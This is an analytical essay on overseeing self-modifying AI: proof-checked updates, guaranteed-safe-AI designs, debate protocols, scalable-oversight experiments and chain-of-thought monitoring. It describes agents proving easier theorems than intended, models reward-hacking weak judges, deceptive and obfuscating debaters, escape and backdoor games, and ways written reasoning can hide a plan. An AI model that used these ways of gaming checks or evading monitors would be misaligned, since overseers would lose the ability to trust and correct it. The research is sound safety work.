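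Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the idea to whole AI systems and the machines they control. In one of their scenarios, terrorists use AI to design a virus, order its DNA from a laboratory and spread it with drones. If the hardware required proofs, the data centre wouldn't run the design program, the DNA synthesiser wouldn't make the sequence and the drones wouldn't take off.

AI would discover the algorithms, write the code and find the proofs. People would keep control of the specification, with help from AI, and would not let AI write the proof checker. The checker for Metamath, a system for computer-checked mathematics, is only 300 lines of Python.

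A checker like this is part of the trusted kernel, the small, fixed part of a system that must be correct for every other guarantee to hold. An overseer has to understand only the specification and the kernel, so the policy lets the overseer verify the system but doesn't make the rest of it easier to understand.

### One change, from proposal to installation

The purchasing agent described earlier could send payment orders only through a filter, which forwarded an order if it was for £1,000 or less and paid a listed supplier. That filter never changed. Suppose the company now needs a faster one and lets the agent write it. The update goes through these steps:

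1. The agent submits the new filter's machine code, with a proof that the code meets the specification.
2. A fixed program, the installer, works out from the code and the specification exactly which theorem the proof has to establish.
3. The checker goes through the proof line by line and confirms that it ends in that theorem.
4. If the proof passes, the installer installs the code it has just examined and records the change. If the proof fails, or the checker runs out of time, the old filter stays.

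Suppose the agent's first draft stores each amount in pence as a 32-bit number, which can't exceed 4,294,967,295. Larger amounts wrap round and start again from zero, so the filter reads an order for £42,950,172.96 as one for £500 and forwards it. Tests on ordinary orders wouldn't reveal this. But the proof has to cover every order, and it fails at the step where the stored amount must equal the real one. The agent can add a line that discards any order too large to store, and the proof then succeeds.

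In step 2, the installer must write the theorem, because an agent that chose its own could prove something easier. Axiom, a company that uses AI agents to verify cryptographic software, guards against this with a tool that checks that the agent has proved the intended theorem.

| Part of the system | Can the agent change it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Planning software, model weights, tools, proof search | Yes, freely | The filter's guarantee holds for any agent |
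| Filter | Yes, with a proof | The checker confirms that the new filter meets the specification |
| Specification | No | With a limit of £100,000, a much worse filter would pass |
| Formal description of the processor | No | A false description allows proofs that don't hold for the real machine |
| Checker and installer | No | A faulty checker could accept anything |
| Connection to the bank | No | A second route would bypass the filter |

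People may still need to change the fixed parts, for example to add a supplier. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest using secure hardware to enforce rules for changing the rules, such as a precisely defined vote. The checker could also be replaced as Milawa's can be, with a proof that the new checker accepts only what the original could have proved.

This acceptance check rejects even good updates if they lack a proof. Partly for this reason, Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, calls proof-carrying code a "structural sacrifice". The loss may be small in practice, because the agent can often rewrite a good program in a form that is easier to prove. Tegmark and Omohundro recommend producing the code and the proof together.

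The trusted part also includes more than the checker. For proofs about a cryptographic system called SP1, the Ethereum Foundation says a reader still has to trust the formal description of the processor, the tools that translate code into the prover's language, the theorem statements and any axioms. Engineers can reduce what must be trusted by proving properties of the machine code directly, so that a faulty compiler can't invalidate the result. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes such a proof for a complete program running under Linux on x86 processors, which are common in PCs and servers.

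### World model, specification and verifier

The purchasing filter's guarantee concerns only the messages it sends. To prove that an AI system's actions won't injure anyone, an overseer also needs a description of how those actions affect the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a design with three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
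- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which provides a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

For a DNA synthesiser, the world model would relate molecular structures to disease. The specification would set a maximum risk that a sequence helps somebody make a pathogen. The verifier would have to show that a requested sequence is within that limit before the machine makes it.

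Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't give this kind of assurance and compare AI with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4%.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none, through simulators nobody can inspect and causal models that experts have fully audited, to models that provably follow from the laws of physics. The top level needs no model because the specification holds in every possible world. The purchasing filter is at this level because its proof makes no assumptions about suppliers or markets. Verifiers range from improvised tests at level 1 to proofs short enough for people to read at level 10. A machine-checked proof too long to read is at level 9, which they consider sufficient.

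The AI system can remain a black box because the verifier can check each output before it takes effect. Dalrymple and colleagues note that the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays it well. Similarly, a model of the world may be easier to understand than a system that acts skilfully in it.

The three parts have developed unevenly. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority but acknowledges that world models with formal guarantees are still hard to build. Since then, the main advance has been in finding proofs, which helps the verifier but doesn't provide the other two parts.

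### How AI has changed the cost

The standard example of how much work formal verification used to take is seL4, an operating system kernel. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. At that rate, a system that changed itself every day could never have a proof for each version.

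In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) expected language models to transform the economics of formal verification, because a proof checker catches their mistakes. Costs fell quickly. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that its model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, writing 13 million lines.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) describes applying the same ability to existing software. Anthropic and Theorem, a company specialising in formal verification, used Claude to prove security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. The proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

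The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by running small test programs on enormous numbers of generated inputs. Claude's proofs turn such tests into general statements. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives their scope. For each of 239 test programs,

for every input under 64 MB, the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion.

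(An assertion is a condition that the programmer writes into the code and that should always hold at that point.) The number of possible inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could never cover them all.

The proofs have several limits:

- They cover a library only as far as the test program uses it.
- They concern single-threaded programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors, and rely on a formal model of the processor and of Linux.
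- They don't establish that the output is right. A decompression library that turned every file into an empty one could still pass.

In some cases Claude also had to fix bugs before the property held. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) reports that Claude found hundreds of bugs that earlier testing had missed, including a memory error in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

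These results aren't directly comparable with seL4's. Its engineers proved that the kernel does what its specification requires, which is a much stronger property than not crashing. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved one result closer to seL4's, that the Linux kernel's implementation of the zlib compression format conforms to the published standard.

For a self-modifying system, automating proofs matters most after the first one. Yampolskiy complained that somebody has to redo a proof about code whenever the code changes. An AI system can now do much of that work, and the overseer can reuse the same specification and checker each time.

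### When the specification leaves something out

A proof can be correct and still establish the wrong thing. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs have become easier to produce, the bottleneck has moved to specifications and models. Even in mathematics, where statements are precise, the formal statement may not match the intended one. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of the 290 machine-checked files accompanying OpenAI's mathematics papers did not state the theorem the paper claimed.

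Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, runs to 17.4 million lines, and six checkers have accepted it. Mathematicians can rely on the proof without reading it because the hypothesis is short and they agree on what it means. They could not rely in the same way on a proof that an AI system "never harms anyone", because there is no agreed statement of that property.

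Dalrymple and colleagues discuss a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the person who follows it. A rule that the chatbot must never give advice it *believes* to be harmful would avoid this problem, but it would require a reliable way to read the chatbot's beliefs. Designers could also use a measurable substitute for harm, such as the number of complaints. But a capable system might lower that number without helping anyone, for example by making it harder to complain.

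Several replies reduce the problem without removing it. Tegmark and Omohundro point out that some valuable properties are easy to specify, such as the requirement that nobody can log in to a computer without valid credentials. AI systems can also help people compare two draft specifications by finding cases where the drafts lead to different results, though people still have to decide which result they want.

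Another approach takes the specification from existing code. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes a program in one proof language and generates the theorem that any correct translation into another must satisfy. An overseer could likewise require a successor to behave exactly as its predecessor did, only faster. This works for optimisations, but it also preserves the predecessor's faults, and it can't specify what a new ability should do.

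Dalrymple and colleagues reply that most approaches to AI safety need some kind of formal objective. This is only partly convincing. Training on people's judgements also depends on an imperfect standard, but it does not require anyone to write a complete definition of harm first.

These problems would remain even if arithmetic had a complete set of axioms and an instant prover, so they don't come from incompleteness. A company that forgot to prohibit theft in its specification could still get a valid proof that a system that steals meets that specification.

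### Networks too large to analyse

Claude's proofs are about ordinary programs, and proving something about Claude itself would be a very different task. Researchers can prove some properties of neural networks, but their methods work best on small networks and simple properties, such as that a slight change to an image won't change the label the network gives it.

One common method calculates a lower and an upper bound for each unit in the network, layer by layer. Suppose the input x lies between 0 and 1, two units each output x, and a third unit subtracts one of these outputs from the other. The result is always 0, but a method that tracks only the range of each output gives bounds of −1 and 1. Such overestimates can build up from layer to layer until the bounds are too wide to be useful. Exact methods avoid this, but in the worst case their running time grows exponentially with the number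 of units.

A more recent kind of proof about large models establishes which model produced an output. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a cryptographic system in which a provider commits to a model and then proves that a response came from it. After an AI modifies itself, this could help an overseer establish which version was running. The proof does not cover how the model behaves, so a provider could produce an equally valid one for an unsafe model.

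Tegmark and Omohundro would avoid the difficulty by not deploying neural networks in powerful systems. They argue that networks are valuable because they learn well, and that ordinary code could run what they have learned just as efficiently. Either an AI system would write what it has learned as code, or researchers would extract the algorithm from the trained network. They concede that an AI system may need human-level intelligence to turn all its knowledge into code, in which case the method could arrive too late.

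Converting a neural network into a verifiable program may also suit some abilities better than others. *The Singapore Consensus* observes that a physicist could write a program to steer a rocket, but not one that reproduces how they recognise their own mother. For abilities like the second, it seems more practical to leave the network as it is and verify its outputs, as Dalrymple and colleagues allow. That works only when the specification is one a verifier can test.

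A fixed network with inputs of limited length and precision has finitely many cases, so incompleteness isn't the obstacle here either. The obstacle is that there are far too many cases to check.

### When the world doesn't match the model

*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel's worry that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. More ordinary physical assumptions have already failed. Dalrymple and colleagues mention formally verified systems whose proofs assumed that the hardware would behave as designed, and which attackers broke into by exploiting the hardware's physical properties.

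Their main reply is that the guarantee can take account of doubts about the model. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, and the system provably stays safe for n steps according to the model, then the chance that it really stays safe is at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in a million, this is about 99.9% after a thousand steps, but only 37% after a million. The calculation also needs a trustworthy value for ε, which has to come from evidence about the world.

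People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing a range of things a person might do, without assigning probabilities, and requiring the system to be safe whichever one they do. Widening the range makes the system safer but limits what it can do. For example, a household robot that had to allow for every possible use of a kitchen knife could never hand one to anybody.

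They also recommend monitoring the running system for signs that the model is wrong, and switching to a simple backup controller if any appear. An overseer could also approve a system for only a limited period, so that errors have less time to accumulate. These measures help most when problems develop slowly enough for someone to notice.

Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system able to carry out dangerous plans reliably would show that sufficiently accurate world models are possible. This doesn't follow as easily as they suggest, because an attacker needs to predict only how one plan will turn out, while a verifier has to cover every way the system might cause harm. The attacker's model might also be part of a neural network that nobody can interpret.

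They argue more persuasively that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a formal model at least makes them explicit so that others can challenge them. False assumptions would make a proof's conclusion unreliable even in a complete theory, so this problem, too, has nothing to do with Gödel's theorem.

### Where incompleteness does matter

Tegmark and Omohundro use Gödel's *completeness* theorem of 1929 to argue for insisting on proof. The theorem states that whatever is true in every interpretation of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. Since real computers have finitely many states, Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, it can be violated, and a sufficiently powerful AI may well find out how.

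The theorem alone proves a weaker claim. If a property can't be proved from the axioms, it fails in some interpretation of them, but that interpretation need not describe the actual machine. One example is the program described earlier that does harm only if it finds a proof of 0 = 1.

That program needs unlimited memory. For a finite machine with a complete description, there is always either a proof or a violation, as the argument says, because somebody could in principle list every state the machine can reach. But even a small machine can have far too many states to list. A safe machine may therefore have no proof that anyone could write down, and failing to find one isn't strong evidence of a flaw. An overseer may still reasonably refuse to run the machine.

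Because of incompleteness, the overseer has to accept the trusted kernel's axioms without proof, and the kernel will reject some safe updates whose proofs need stronger axioms. Engineers verifying ordinary software rarely run into this. When they do, people should decide whether to add an axiom, because an agent that could add axioms itself could adopt a false one and use it to prove any update safe.

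## Whether a weaker overseer can check a stronger system

A proof needs a specification, and for many properties people care about, nobody can write one. An overseer then has to judge the system by other means, even if the system is far more capable than the overseer. A second AI system could supervise the first. Gumbau Mezquita argues that this can never give a lasting guarantee, because the second system would need a supervisor for the same reasons as the first.

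### The regress of supervisors

The argument imagines a tower of systems M₀, M₁, M₂ and so on, in which each system supervises the one before it. There are two possibilities for M₁:

- If M₁ is weaker than M₀, it can examine only a limited part of M₀'s behaviour. M₀ could start misbehaving on a single input outside that part, and M₁ would still approve it.
- If M₁ is powerful enough to represent everything M₀ might do, it is a general, self-modifying system too. The theorem about the set K then applies, so no general method can tell whether such a supervisor will still be reliable after its next change. M₂ could check M₁, but the same theorem applies to M₂.

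A finite tower always has an unsupervised system at the top, and an infinite tower has no level at which the difficulty disappears.

The argument about strong supervisors assumes that they modify themselves, but a supervisor can be powerful without doing so. A Python interpreter can run any Python program without changing its own code. An overseer could likewise freeze M₁ and let only M₀ change. Somebody would still have to establish that M₁ is reliable, but only once. The theorem about K doesn't rule out a proof about one particular supervisor. Milawa's original checker is a fixed supervisor of this kind. The drawback of freezing M₁ is that M₀ may keep improving until it is far more capable than M₁.

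The argument about weak supervisors assumes that M₁ can judge M₀ only by watching how it behaves on a limited set of inputs. But M₁ could also require M₀ to justify itself and then check the justification, which in the simplest case is a written proof. Complexity theorists have shown that a weak supervisor can check even more if it can also ask questions.

### Questioning a more powerful system

In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited computing power. The verifier doesn't trust the prover, so the method has to meet two conditions:

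- completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover can convince the verifier with high probability;
- soundness: if the claim is false, no prover can convince the verifier except with a small probability.

Suppose a host can't taste any difference between two wines, but a guest claims they are different. The host secretly tosses a coin to choose a bottle, pours a glass from it, and asks the guest which bottle it came from. A guest who can taste the difference is always right. If the wines are identical, the guest can't tell which bottle was chosen and is right half the time. A bluffing guest therefore has a 1/2²⁰ chance, about one in a million, of being right in all 20 of 20 rounds. If the guest does get all 20 right, the host can be almost certain that the wines differ without being able to taste the difference.

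Adi Shamir proved around 1990 that every problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory has an interactive proof with a fast verifier. Gumbau Mezquita uses the difficulty of such problems to argue that even a single fixed machine can be too hard to check. Shamir's theorem shows that, with a prover's help, an overseer can easily check the answer to a problem that is too hard for it to solve alone. But the prover may need an enormous amount of computing time, and the theorem doesn't help with undecidable problems.

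Shamir's method also requires a complete mathematical description of the calculation. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) point out in *How to Avoid Debate* that nobody has such a description of human judgement, so a calculation that depends on it has to treat it as an oracle. No interactive proof system works for every calculation of this kind. If a conclusion depends on a million human judgements all being right, the verifier may have to check every one. Chen and colleagues therefore construct proofs for robust calculations, whose results stay the same if a small fraction of the judgements change.

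A conference schedule shows how much robustness matters. Suppose an organiser checks a schedule against 1,000 requirements, picking them at random. If the schedule breaks just one, the organiser needs about 4,600 checks for a 99% chance of finding it, which is more work than going through the whole list. But if the organiser only wants to rule out a schedule that breaks at least a tenth of its requirements, 44 checks give the same 99% chance, however long the list is.

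Human checkers also make mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, analyse reviews in which a single failed check leads to rejection. Each extra check makes a false claim less likely to pass, but also raises the chance of rejecting a true one. If the organiser wrongly fails a requirement 1% of the time, a perfect schedule passes all 44 checks only 64% of the time.

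### Adding an opponent

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second AI system that has an incentive to expose the first. The two systems answer a question and take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which system gave the most true and useful information, and that system wins while the other loses. The proposal assumes that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

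Suppose Alice claims that there are 26 prime numbers up to 100, when there are actually 25. The judge can't count them all, but can add small numbers and tell whether a single number is prime. The debate could go as follows:

1. Alice divides the total, claiming 15 primes up to 50 and 11 from 51 to 100.
2. Bob challenges the range from 51 to 100, which really contains 10.
3. Alice claims 6 primes from 51 to 75 and 5 from 76 to 100. Bob challenges the range from 76 to 100, which really contains 4.
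4. After four more divisions, Alice has to claim that 100 is prime. The judge can see that it isn't, so Bob wins.

If Alice's total is false, at least one part must also be false, no matter how she divides it. For primes up to a billion, about 30 divisions are enough.

Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect play, debate lets a fast judge settle any problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Interactive proofs reach the same class of problems, but the debate theorem still holds when some steps depend on human judgement. The judge doesn't have to find the false step, because the opposing debater does. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) measures the judge's work by how many bits of the debate the judge must inspect, and finds that very few are enough even for complex tasks.

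Perfect play is a demanding assumption because it can require unlimited computing power. The debaters must also compete instead of colluding, and the judge must judge the final step correctly. Irving and colleagues describe the link with complexity theory as only an analogy for debates between real AI systems.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Bob could refute Alice's claim about primes only because he knew how many there were in each range. In 2020, Beth Barnes described a case where Bob lacks such knowledge. Suppose N is the product of two huge secret primes, and Alice claims that N is prime. A fast test shows both debaters that it isn't, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. Alice divides the numbers from 2 to √N into 100 ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but can't tell which, so he will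 probably challenge a true one and lose.

Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it also arose in debate experiments. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. An honest debater can then win with a realistic amount of computing power, but only if the argument is short enough to write out.

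Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the repeated division but no longer require Bob to find the flaw. Their protocol works roughly like this:

1. Alice gives her answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer to the question is yes.
2. Alice divides the question into subclaims, and Bob estimates how likely each one is to be true.
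3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. They repeat steps 2 and 3 until they reach a claim simple enough for a person to judge.

Alice earns a reward if her first answer matches Bob's view, and further rewards for spotting errors in his estimates. In the example, Bob can be certain that one of Alice's 100 claims is false and still give each a 99% chance of being true. Whichever range Alice picks, her claim about it is probably true, so his estimate is wrong by only one percentage point and she gains almost nothing.

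The theorem also needs a measure of how much a conclusion depends on individual subclaims. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer has at most an ε chance of changing, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of changing. For a debate with d levels, the theorem guarantees that:

- an honest Alice who can answer all her subclaims, and whose argument is ρ-stable, can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on nearly every question, whatever Bob does;
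- for any strategy Alice uses, some strategy for Bob keeps her average reward to at most that amount multiplied by the fraction of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error.

If Alice could answer nearly all questions honestly with stable arguments, training that reaches the right kind of equilibrium makes her answer nearly all of them correctly. The guarantee applies only on average over questions, and Bob's best strategy may depend on Alice's. The computation he needs can also grow like 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of subclaims at each step. With ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

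An early version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and then worked with Jonah Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol.

### A simpler protocol with a stronger guarantee

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Bob can choose subclaims at random, and Alice loses if her argument depends too much on a few of them. Suppose Alice argues that most of 99 scientific papers support a treatment by claiming that 66 of them do. If most are actually against it, Alice must have misdescribed at least 17 of those 66, so Bob has about a 26% chance of finding a false claim by picking one at random. If Alice had claimed that only 50 papers support the treatment, Bob could win by pointing out that a single mistake could reverse the result.

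In general, Bob calculates a sensitivity for each of Alice's arguments, and she loses if it is above an agreed limit ρ. Otherwise the calculation tells him how often to pick each subclaim, and they repeat the process for the one he picks. If Alice's original answer is wrong, she loses a debate with d levels with probability at least

1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and five levels, about 4,700 debates give at least a 99% chance of catching a wrong answer. If every claim has 99 subclaims, checking everything would mean examining about 9.5 billion final claims.

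This guarantee covers each individual question, and honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also show that no protocol can do much better if it learns about human judgement only by asking for particular judgements. Any such protocol needs a number of judgements roughly proportional to ρᵈ, where ρ is now the sensitivity of the best available argument at each step.

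The limit on sensitivity rules out many of the claims an overseer would most like to check. Suppose Alice claims that a successor behaves safely in each of a million situations. A single exception would make this false, so its sensitivity is a million and she loses under any practical limit, even if she is right. She could instead defend the weaker claim that the successor fails in fewer than 1% of the situations, while still asserting that it behaves safely in each one. At least 10,000 of those million subclaims would have to be false to overturn the weaker claim, so its sensitivity is only 100. This kind of debate can efficiently show that failures are rare among the situations considered, but not that they never happen. The original kind of debate can check the claim that they never happen, provided that Bob can find an exception if there is one.

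These theorems all concern questions with definite answers and assume that the final human judgements are correct. If judges consistently misunderstand a certain kind of statement, a dishonest debater can steer the debate towards it. A correct verdict also doesn't guarantee that the debaters are harmless. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that honest debaters might use their statements to disclose information they shouldn't.

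### How success falls as the gap grows

In practice, people might build Gumbau Mezquita's tower from the bottom up, with a trusted system overseeing a slightly stronger one, which would oversee a stronger one still. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimated how well this would work by having language models play four games in which one side tried to defeat oversight and the other tried to prevent this. The researchers fitted lines relating each model's skill at a game to its general ability, then used those lines to predict how often oversight would succeed with the best number of intermediate steps.

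The table gives their predictions for a 400-point gap in general ability. On the rating scale they used, a player with a 400-point advantage wins about 10 games out of 11.

| Game | What the overseer has to do | Predicted success |
|---|---|---:|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden killer among the players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice malicious behaviour hidden in a program | 10.0% |
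| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping a fictional company | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the other games, but a judge who chose at random in a debate would be right half the time. More encouragingly, stronger judges did better in the debates, and stronger debaters were no better at misleading them. The evidence is clearly limited because the models were only acting deceptively, as their prompts told them to, and newer models are far more capable.

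### Training systems to be easier to check

Developers can also train a stronger model to give answers that a weaker one can check. According to Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, a 2024 study by Kirchner and colleagues found that this training also made solutions easier for people with limited time to check. But it can make the answers less accurate, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. Legibility here means how easily someone can check an answer, which may have little to do with how the model reached it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) leaves the model that solves the problem unchanged and trains a second model to rewrite its solution in a checkable form. This made the solutions easier to check without reducing accuracy, but the experiments didn't measure how much it helped people.

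Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested debate as a training method in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't have the answers. When the model trained without an opponent, it learned to convince the judge of wrong answers, so its reward rose while its accuracy fell. When a critic could point out mistakes, the judge remained about as reliable as before.

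Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without, compared with 77.3% for a model trained using the correct answers. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, but accuracy also held up as training continued, which matters because developers without an answer key wouldn't know when to stop. The critic needed a word limit because, in early tests without one, it won almost every debate by writing at length. Kenton and colleagues think critics would probably learn to exploit the judge by default.

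### Weaker models and people as judges

Debate can also help a weaker judge without extra training, but only under certain conditions. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and logic puzzles. One copy of the stronger model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no difference in the other two.

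The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and when the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rebuttals added no measurable benefit. With only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues can't separate the effects of these two conditions from those of general differences in ability. An overseer could still test for both conditions before relying on a particular judge.

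Weak judges may do better if the stronger systems cooperate with each other. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement step by step instead of trying to win. Compared with debate, this raised the weakest judge's accuracy by 6.3% on average, but two stronger judges did slightly worse.

Early experiments with human judges had mixed results on whether debate helps. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) explains that the more successful studies used longer debates, let judges ask questions, and gave debaters a text that the judges couldn't see.

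*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people in total. Participants chose between a true and a false statement about an unfamiliar scientific or technological topic, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, a modest gain given that guessing would give 50%. When a single AI system argued for one answer and participants could question it, accuracy didn't improve.

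Weaker AI judges had mixed results. In one setting, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could have been due to chance. Combining people's votes in a weighted vote raised their accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, but panels of AI judges did not improve significantly. When several similar AI judges discussed a case, those in the minority gave in more often when they were right than when they were wrong. In more diverse panels, they gave in more often when they were wrong.

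## Whether people can still read the system's reasoning after it changes

An overseer may be able to check a system's answers without being able to follow how it reaches them. Each change can make this harder, since the changed system may give the same answers for different reasons. Yampolskiy (2019) argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* that the problem is unavoidable for advanced AI. Such a system could not accurately explain some of its decisions, and people could not understand some of the accurate explanations it could give.

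### Why a short explanation must be wrong somewhere

Yampolskiy describes a neural network that approves or rejects mortgages by combining 100 facts about each applicant. An explanation that lists all 100 facts and every weight is just a copy of the network. Naming only the two most important facts makes the explanation easy to follow but leaves out 98 others that also contributed. Yampolskiy concludes that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable.

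This conclusion is too strong. Suppose the network adds up points and approves any total above zero. If an applicant's income and savings add 60 points, and the other 98 facts could never take away more than 40, then "your income and savings were enough" is a short, true and sufficient explanation of the approval. An explanation of one decision doesn't have to describe how the network treats other applicants.

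Yampolskiy also argues from data compression. There are 2ᴺ strings of N bits and only 2ᴺ − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. This doesn't show that an AI system's decisions are among the strings that can't be shortened.

Another of Yampolskiy's arguments treats decisions as mathematical conjectures and explanations as their proofs. By Gödel's first theorem, some truths have no proof in a given theory, so some decisions would have no explanation. But the theorem could at most prevent an explanation of why a decision was right. The record of a program's steps still explains how it reached the decision, because the record is itself a proof that the program produced that output. That record may be billions of lines long, though, and Yampolskiy is more persuasive about this problem. He notes that anyone could in principle convert a neural network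 into a huge tree of "if" statements, which people could read but not understand.

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, gives the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity an exact form. Let f be the function that a system computes, and let g be a simpler function that serves as an explanation of f. K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Then

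if K(g) < K(f), there is some input x for which g(x) ≠ f(x).

The proof is that if f and g agreed on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could not be larger than K(g).

The theorem guarantees only that a shorter explanation will be wrong for at least one input. Suppose a system answers "no" to every 1,000-bit input except one, which its designer picked at random. A complete description takes about 1,000 bits, because it has to identify the exception. The explanation "it always answers no" is far shorter and is wrong for one input in 2¹⁰⁰⁰. The theorem applies equally whether that error never matters or the exception is a secret password that makes the system misbehave.

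Rao also claims a stronger result about random functions, but it can't be right as stated. Rao says that for nearly every function from n yes-or-no inputs to a yes-or-no answer, any explanation even slightly shorter than the full table of answers would be wrong at least a quarter of the time. With 20 inputs, the table has 1,048,576 entries, and an explanation that lists 99% of them and guesses the rest is wrong at most 1% of the time. Rao's proof works for explanations shorter than about 18% of the table. But trained models are nothing like random functions. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits, while a full table for 1,000-bit inputs would have about 10³⁰¹ entries, so the model is already an extremely short description of its own behaviour.

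### What an overseer can do with a partial explanation

Overseers rarely need an explanation that covers every input. Rao argues that an explanation limited to one region of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole system and still be accurate there. After a self-modification, the overseer may mainly want to know what changed, and the answer can be short even if neither version has a short description. If a purchasing agent's successor differs only in no longer ordering from one supplier, one sentence can describe the difference.

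*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) points out that an overseer who monitors a model's written reasoning doesn't need a completely faithful account of how the model works, as long as any thinking left out of the text serves harmless tasks. An overseer looking for plans to disable a log needs the text to reveal any such plan, but not how the model chose its variable names.

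### Why written reasoning can reveal a plan

Many language models write out their working, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. A model produces this text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the calculation for each token passes through a fixed number of layers. The model can therefore take only a limited number of steps in a row before it has to write something down. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares the text to the scratchpad a person might use for a hard maths problem. The model writes down an intermediate result and then reads it back as input for the next step.

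If a harmful plan takes more steps than the model can manage between tokens, the model has to write out part of the plan, where a person or another model can read it. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers from several competing laboratories, called this a new and fragile opportunity for AI safety. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), OpenAI thinks its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught its agents' July 2026 attack on Hugging Face if the monitor had been running.

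A plan that passes through a model's chain of thought may not be readable there. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports monitoring failures on tasks that the model could not do without its chain of thought, although the experiments covered only harmless behaviour. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways readable text can misrepresent a model's reasoning, each needing a different test.

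| Problem | What happens | How researchers test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Rationalisation | The model settles on an answer first and then writes a plausible justification | Add a hint that changes the answer, and see whether the text mentions the hint |
| Scaffolding | Writing gives the model room for extra calculation, but the words don't describe that calculation | Alter the text, and see whether the answers get worse as expected |
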